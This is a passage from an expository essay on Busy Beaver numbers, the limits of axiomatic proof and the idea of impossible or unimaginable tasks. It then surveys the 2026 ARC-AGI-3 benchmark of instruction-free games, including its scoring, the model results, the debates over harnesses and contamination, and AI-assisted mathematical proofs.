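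The mathematician Tibor Radó found a way to compress this table in 1962. His Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops. *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers* (2026) explains that S(n) exists for every n because there are only finitely many machines of each size. Anyone who knew S(n) could in principle decide whether an n-state machine stops by running it for S(n) steps, just as they could use the longest running time of programs of a given length in bits.

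| States | Machines | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | about 7 billion | 107 |
| 5 | about 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | unknown |

Therefore, no program can calculate S(n) for every n, and people have to extend the table one size at a time. The basic method is to list the machines, run them, discard those that show signs of running forever, and see which of the others takes longest (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The hard part is proving that a machine will never stop.

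*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports how an online collaboration settled the five-state case. The collaborators cut the number of machines to check from 16.7 trillion to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones. They then wrote a series of programs called deciders, each of which can settle a large family of machines. No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so these needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. The collaborators checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the proof for another proof checker, Lean, and the translation of the proofs for the last two machines was complete by 25 July.

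The six-state case may be far harder. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, one six-state machine stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. This lower bound is a tower of 10s whose height is a second tower of 10s, and the height of that second tower is 10↑↑8. Another six-state machine, Antihydra, may or may not stop. Finding out requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about what happens when one repeats a simple rule for turning one whole number into another.

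There are about 10¹²⁰ machines with 29 states, so a table of one-bit answers for them would use all the memory of the observable universe. But the answer for any single machine is one bit. For the machine Antihydra, either a trivial program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "never stops" gives the right answer. Printing the right answer is therefore a possible task, even though nobody yet knows which program does it.

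### Questions that the standard axioms leave open

Some machines run forever, but nobody will ever be able to prove it using the usual rules of mathematics. Most mathematicians work within a system of axioms called ZF, often adding the axiom of choice, which makes no difference to which machines one can prove run forever. One can build a machine that lists everything that follows from ZF and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever. But Kurt Gödel's work shows that nobody can then prove the consistency of ZF from ZF, so nobody can prove from ZF that the machine never stops.

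So nobody can use ZF to establish the Busy Beaver number for machines of that size. If someone could, they could also prove in ZF that the machine hadn't stopped after that many steps. That would prove that it never stops, and therefore that ZF is consistent.

Researchers have competed to find the smallest such machine. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the history, some of which is in this table:

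| Date | States |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 |
| Later in May 2016 | 748 |
| August 2024 | 636 |
| August 2025 | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 |

AI systems contributed to the last three records. For example, Elliot Glazer used ChatGPT to find the 230-state machine, and Vladimir Reshetnikov used Claude to produce a computer-checkable proof for the 215-state one. A machine can use fewer states if it searches for contradictions in a simpler theory that is consistent if and only if the standard axioms are. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) describes the theory behind the 230-state machine as surprisingly small, apparently with a single pattern for all its axioms. In a later post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an announcement of a 192-state machine found with an AI system's help.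 That machine tests New Foundations, a weaker set theory, so it doesn't break the record for ZF.

The smallest size at which ZF fails to determine the Busy Beaver number is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20.

These questions are short, since about 4,200 bits, or half a kilobyte, are enough to specify any machine with 215 states. Mathematicians can settle the question for more machines by adopting stronger axioms, but each stronger set of axioms that a program can list also leaves some machines unsettled. An AI system that only drew conclusions from one fixed set of axioms would keep meeting questions it couldn't settle without a new assumption, however much memory it had.

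### Answering a request for the impossible

A defender of the finite count can reply that an impossible task is still described by a finite text, and that responding well to that text is possible. If someone asks for a perpetual motion machine, a good response explains energy conservation and perhaps suggests a solar panel. If someone asks whether Thomson's lamp ends up on or off, a good response asks how the lamp is wired. If someone asks for a program that decides halting for every machine, a good response could give Turing's proof and a program that works for every machine with up to five states. There are only finitely many requests of any given maximum length, so imagining impossible tasks doesn't create infinitely many responses to learn.

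However, the customer who asked for a machine and got an explanation still has no machine. Performing a task and responding to a request for it are different tasks, and on Deutsch's definition the impossible one is still a task. The reply is right about AI systems, because failing at something no physical system could do is not a weakness of any particular system, but it doesn't show that all tasks are possible.

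Responding well also requires recognising which requests are impossible, and no program can do this for every request. "Run this machine until it stops, then tell me what is on the tape" is impossible if the machine never stops. A program that could always tell whether such a request is possible would solve the halting problem. Answering "I don't know" to every request would be honest, but it would not be responding well.

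If someone asks whether the 215-state machine stops, the best answer is that it runs forever if ZF is consistent, and that in that case nobody can prove this from ZF alone. People can give this answer instead of "I don't know" because they designed the machine to search for a contradiction in ZF. Most machines of that size have no known purpose that could guide an answer.

Physics can rule out one request and allow another that is very similar. Deutsch gives the example of turning a mass m of hydrogen into a larger mass M of gold, which is impossible with less energy than (M − m)c². Making one gram of gold from half a gram of hydrogen takes at least 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what a large power station produces in half a day. The task is impossible with slightly less energy but may be possible with a thousand times as much. If Marletto and colleagues are right that there are impossible tasks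 near every possible one, a system can't judge whether a request is possible just by how closely it resembles tasks that people have done.

Experts have underestimated what people could achieve. Finding S(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present" to Radó in 1963, but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. A system that relied on his prediction would have turned down a task that people completed in 2024. Deutsch notes that people once disputed whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible, and that such disputes have so far depended more on intuition than on fundamental theory.

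The reply is therefore a better defense of the claim that the number of tasks is finite than of the claim that no task has to be new. Before 1936, a good response to a request for a universal halting checker required a proof that nobody had found. The request would have been on a finite list of every text short enough to fit on a postcard, but answering it well would have been new to everyone.

### Wolpert on what people cannot imagine

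In all three examples, people imagine something that physics or logic rules out. Wolpert worries about the opposite, that reality may contain things people could never imagine. He compares us to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't answer questions about physics or even conceive of what a question is. Understanding reality may require other concepts, as basic as the idea of a question, that humans can never grasp.

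Wolpert sets aside the halting problem and Gödel's theorems, because people who can prove that they will never have some piece of knowledge can at least conceive of having it. He also sets aside facts that are merely out of reach, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had.

Wolpert's main evidence is that human mathematics has the same form as human language. Every theorem and proof is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. Reality may happen to fit that form, but Wolpert thinks it at least as plausible that people notice only the parts that do. An ant that understood the world through chemical trails might likewise think its theory covered everything. He asks what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, or if a proof were a continuous curve instead of a list of steps.

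Wolpert also argues from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive, and survival didn't require understanding all of physical reality. This makes it reasonable to expect gaps in human understanding, although it doesn't show how large they are. People have learned a great deal that was no use for survival at the time, but Wolpert suggests that tools, language and culture may have extended their original abilities without adding wholly new ones.

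A statistical argument that Wolpert calls "admittedly crude" is much weaker. Billions of other species can't fully understand reality, so by a standard rule for predicting the next case from earlier ones, humans almost certainly can't either. But the same reasoning would show that humans almost certainly can't write, since none of those species can.

Wolpert acknowledges that his essay is itself a finite sequence of symbols, so by its own argument it may be incomplete. Some aspect of reality that people can't conceive of might even refute it. He replies that this possibility is no reason to reject the argument, just as mathematicians keep their theorems even though they can't prove their axioms are consistent.

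If the physical premise is correct, the finite count already includes mappings that nobody has thought of, so unimaginable tasks don't add to it. But Wolpert's worry also applies to the premise, because the limit on distinguishable states comes from human physics, which people express in finite strings of symbols. If that physics describes only a small part of reality, the count may leave out most of what could happen. Nobody can rule this out, but it gives no particular reason to think the true number is infinite.

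Tasks of Wolpert's sort would be an extreme case of tasks that are new in kind, because no human would ever have the words to describe them, whereas the clerk's descendants eventually learned the word "browser". People could not give such a task to an AI system, and if a system performed it anyway, they could not recognise what it had done.

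## How AI systems perform on tasks they have not met before

People can test an AI system only on tasks whose results they can recognise, but they can invent such a task, keep it secret and watch how the system first attempts it. The main test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started, released it in March 2026 to measure intelligence, which Chollet defines as efficiency in learning new skills. The best score by an AI model rose from 0.5% in March to 100% in November, although the highest scores depend on how much the test software lets a model remember.

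### A game without instructions

One of the games, known only as cd82, shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can turn a bucket and dip it in paint, and wins a level when the result matches a target in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player any of this. People see a picture and have to work out which shapes are objects, what each button does and what counts as winning. An AI model has to do the same from a grid of numbers that stand for colours. It also receives a list of available actions and a short message that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

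The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has at most five buttons, an undo button and the option of clicking on a square. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

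The designers assumed that players have only what psychologists call core knowledge. Players need to understand that objects persist and can collide and that some figures pursue goals, and they need to know a little about shapes and gravity. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so knowing a language or a culture gives no advantage.

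Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical check, the designers counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If each game needs a 1,000-line program, the two are too similar when a joint program needs 1,000 lines or fewer. This check is lenient. Two games whose programs share 900 of their 1,000 lines would pass, because the joint program needs 1,100 lines, which is only 45% shorter than 2,000.

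ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

A score on the public games can mean very little. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves. The program is a small version of Block's lookup table. It works because the games respond the same way every time, but it would be useless on a private game.

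### How people did

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and each person had only one attempt at it. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level.

People can solve all the games because ARC Prize revised or dropped the ones they couldn't, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve a typical game. The rows of the table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, succeeded. Eight of eleven people finished the game with the bucket. All ten who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

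### How the score works

For each level that a system completes, its score is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human number is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the median is 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. A system that needs fewer actions than the median can score up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a low score on another level of the same game.

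The 1% in this example is theoretical, because ARC Prize limits costs by stopping a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The system in the example would reach that limit after 50 actions and score zero, and the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight, the second 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. A game's score can't exceed the weight of the completed levels, which is 10/15 here, so speed on easy levels can't make up for failing a hard one. The final score is the average across all games.

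### Results in 2026

At ARC-AGI-3's release in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games at 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. If every game had five levels, a system could get 0.5% by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 games and failing every other level. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.78% in July, and The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%.

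In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and the higher one from a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

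By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models above 97%, led by GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | 0.50% |
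| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many cheaper models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3, even when they do well on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a system sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. The older test supplies the examples, whereas in ARC-AGI-3's games a system has to decide which actions will produce informative examples.

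ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems that have been prepared for the games and run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, which was not enough for the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an openly available model and a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses with short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, which they could consult later in the game.

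### What the harness changed

OpenAI's engineers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning the model had written before choosing its move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

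The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per square, a screen takes 4,096 characters, so the record can hold about 42 screens. A model could therefore lose the record of what a button did and have to use more actions to test it again.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

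The effect is larger for Astra. The standard harness now keeps any notes the model writes in its replies, while the provider adapter also keeps reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

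With the standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning effort set to none (35.2%) than with it set to low (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Other harnesses give a model a method as well as a memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one that has the model write the rules of each game as a program. The model checks the program against everything that has happened so far, then uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the gain.

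A method that suits one game may not help with another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a version of the game tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who build them.

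This objection applies less to memory. Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the game that it hasn't worked out for itself, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. The adapter's scores are therefore good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules. The standard scores measure how well a model chooses what to write down when it will lose the rest of its reasoning, which is a useful but narrower skill.

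### What the models did with unfamiliar rules

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 records of games played by two earlier models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, the models identified what an action did but didn't work out why it mattered. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by the fourth step that one action turned a bucket, and by the sixth that another used paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the target, and it scored zero.

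The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated the bucket game as a simulation of falling sand and a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. It then wasted actions testing rules from the familiar games.

Winning one level didn't always help with the next. Opus 4.7 won the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions using the wrong theory that clicking teleported a character. That level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

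Astra wrote down the rules it discovered in a compact notation it made up during the game. In one game, it named moving parts by their colour numbers and recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It also noted the coordinates of the control for each operation. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards. Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one to predict where moving patrols would go. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

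With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they won. Instead, it found that the leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works.

### Criticisms of the scoring

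ARC Prize's charts put human performance at 100%, but most of its testers would have scored much less. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48%. The figures differ partly because the human number for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. ARC Prize's central claim is only that untrained people can solve every game, and its testing supports that. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games, which is about 62 points below the human score in the charts, is only about ten points below the estimated average.

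Squaring also gives a low score to a system that solves every level but does so slowly. If it took twice as many actions as people, it would score 25%. ARC Prize replies that without squaring it would score 50%, which would hardly distinguish a system that understands a game from one that succeeds by trying many moves. ARC Prize adapted the formula from a robot navigation measure that counts the length of a robot's path as well as whether the robot arrives.

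ARC Prize did change two other parts of the score. It originally compared the number of actions a system took on each level with that of the second-best person. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that number impossible to match, however well someone played afterwards, so ARC Prize switched to the median. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because players who beat the human benchmark on every level but one could still score below 100% overall. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

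Counting actions leaves out thinking. Between moves, a model can reason for any length of time, or try a plan thousands of times in a program it wrote, without adding to its count. The people had no notepad and couldn't run programs. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize reports costs alongside scores, and argues that the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed, which is what it wants to measure.

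The dispute over harnesses ended in a compromise. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted OpenAI's two settings as fair because OpenAI hadn't developed them for the games and anyone who uses its models can turn them on. He thought different settings for different companies were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses. Even so, many articles compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits its own coverage did the same. With the standard harness for both models, the score still rose eightfold in about two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

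### Which sense of "new" the games test

Each private game is at least a new instance, because a system has not met its exact screens before. Most of the games are probably also new to the system, since they require rules that it has not learned and that nobody supplies, such as the bucket's link to the target. But a system can find such rules by a method it already has, for example by pressing each button, guessing what it does and checking the guess.

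None of the games is new in kind. The designers used only objects, shapes and forces that people already understand. A designer also wrote a description of each game, and colleagues reviewed it, before anyone built the game. The results therefore don't test the claim by Roli, Succi and Kauffman that AI cannot do what is unprestatable, meaning what nobody can describe in advance. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world, and that Astra's success does not make it an artificial general intelligence.

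Whether a game is new to a system also depends on the system's training data. ARC Prize believes the leading models were trained, by accident or design, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the test's colour codes, but the testers had not mentioned the codes or the name of the test. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, and could produce millions of puzzles this way.

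A puzzle that once required a system to find a new rule becomes familiar once the system has practiced on enough similar ones. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, but we can't tell from scores alone how much of such a rise comes from better learning and how much from practice. Companies could also generate thousands of games without instructions for their systems to practice on. ARC Prize tries to delay this by making its private games different from its public ones, and by keeping systems built specially for the games off its official leaderboard.

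ARC Prize plans to release another test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Old questions with new answers

Open problems in mathematics offer a different kind of evidence, because nobody knows their answers beforehand. ARC-AGI-3's designers knew how to win every game, so any system that won one discovered only what people already knew.

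Scott Aaronson writes on his blog that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the rows of a two-by-two grid are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, which are all added in the permanent, while some are subtracted in the determinant. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

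The same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, so part of the credit belongs to a person. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

Neither was a new kind of question. Mathematicians had stated both exactly, in existing terms, decades before there were language models, but nobody had known the answers. The proofs are far too long for any computer to find by trying every string of symbols, so the systems must have had some way to narrow the search, either from mathematics they had learned or from something they worked out along the way.

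People disagree about how much invention this took. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers said that the leading systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The organisers group this ability with those that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration, and treat invention as a further step. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has called technology companies' AI proofs "toxic waste" and faulted them for lacking understanding. His complaint is about what mathematicians can learn from the proofs. It doesn't settle whether the systems invented anything, because a proof could contain a new idea that nobody has yet identified.

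Announcements of solved problems also don't show how often AI systems fail. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions on one day in November, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of problems its systems tried.

A smaller test does give a success rate. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems and 24 hours, with no human help. The best system, a harness built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of them for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. Together, the systems solved all ten, although the one built on an openly available model solved none. Every problem was known to have a solution of at most 12 pages, so the test doesn't show how the systems would do on problems with much longer solutions or no solution.

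### Easy questions and close variants

Systems that can solve research problems still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such questions and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, those five averaged 86%.

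The size of the drop depends on whether a model fails the same questions each time. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions and no others would score 97% by both standards. A model with the same accuracy whose mistakes were spread at random would get five tries in a row right only 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of the time. The best models dropped by about 11 points, so they often failed a variant or a repeat of a question they could answer.

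A close variant is a new instance only in the mildest sense, and a repeated question isn't new at all, so these failures have little to do with how many tasks are possible or whether anyone could describe those tasks in advance. A pocket calculator that gave the right sum 97% of the time would have a good general method but poor reliability. For someone who needs a task done many times without supervision, reliability may matter more than whether the system can cope with an unfamiliar game.

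The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how models do on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with questions in text. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this difficulty by giving models the colour of every square as a number, so a model can do well at the games even if it can't read photographs reliably.
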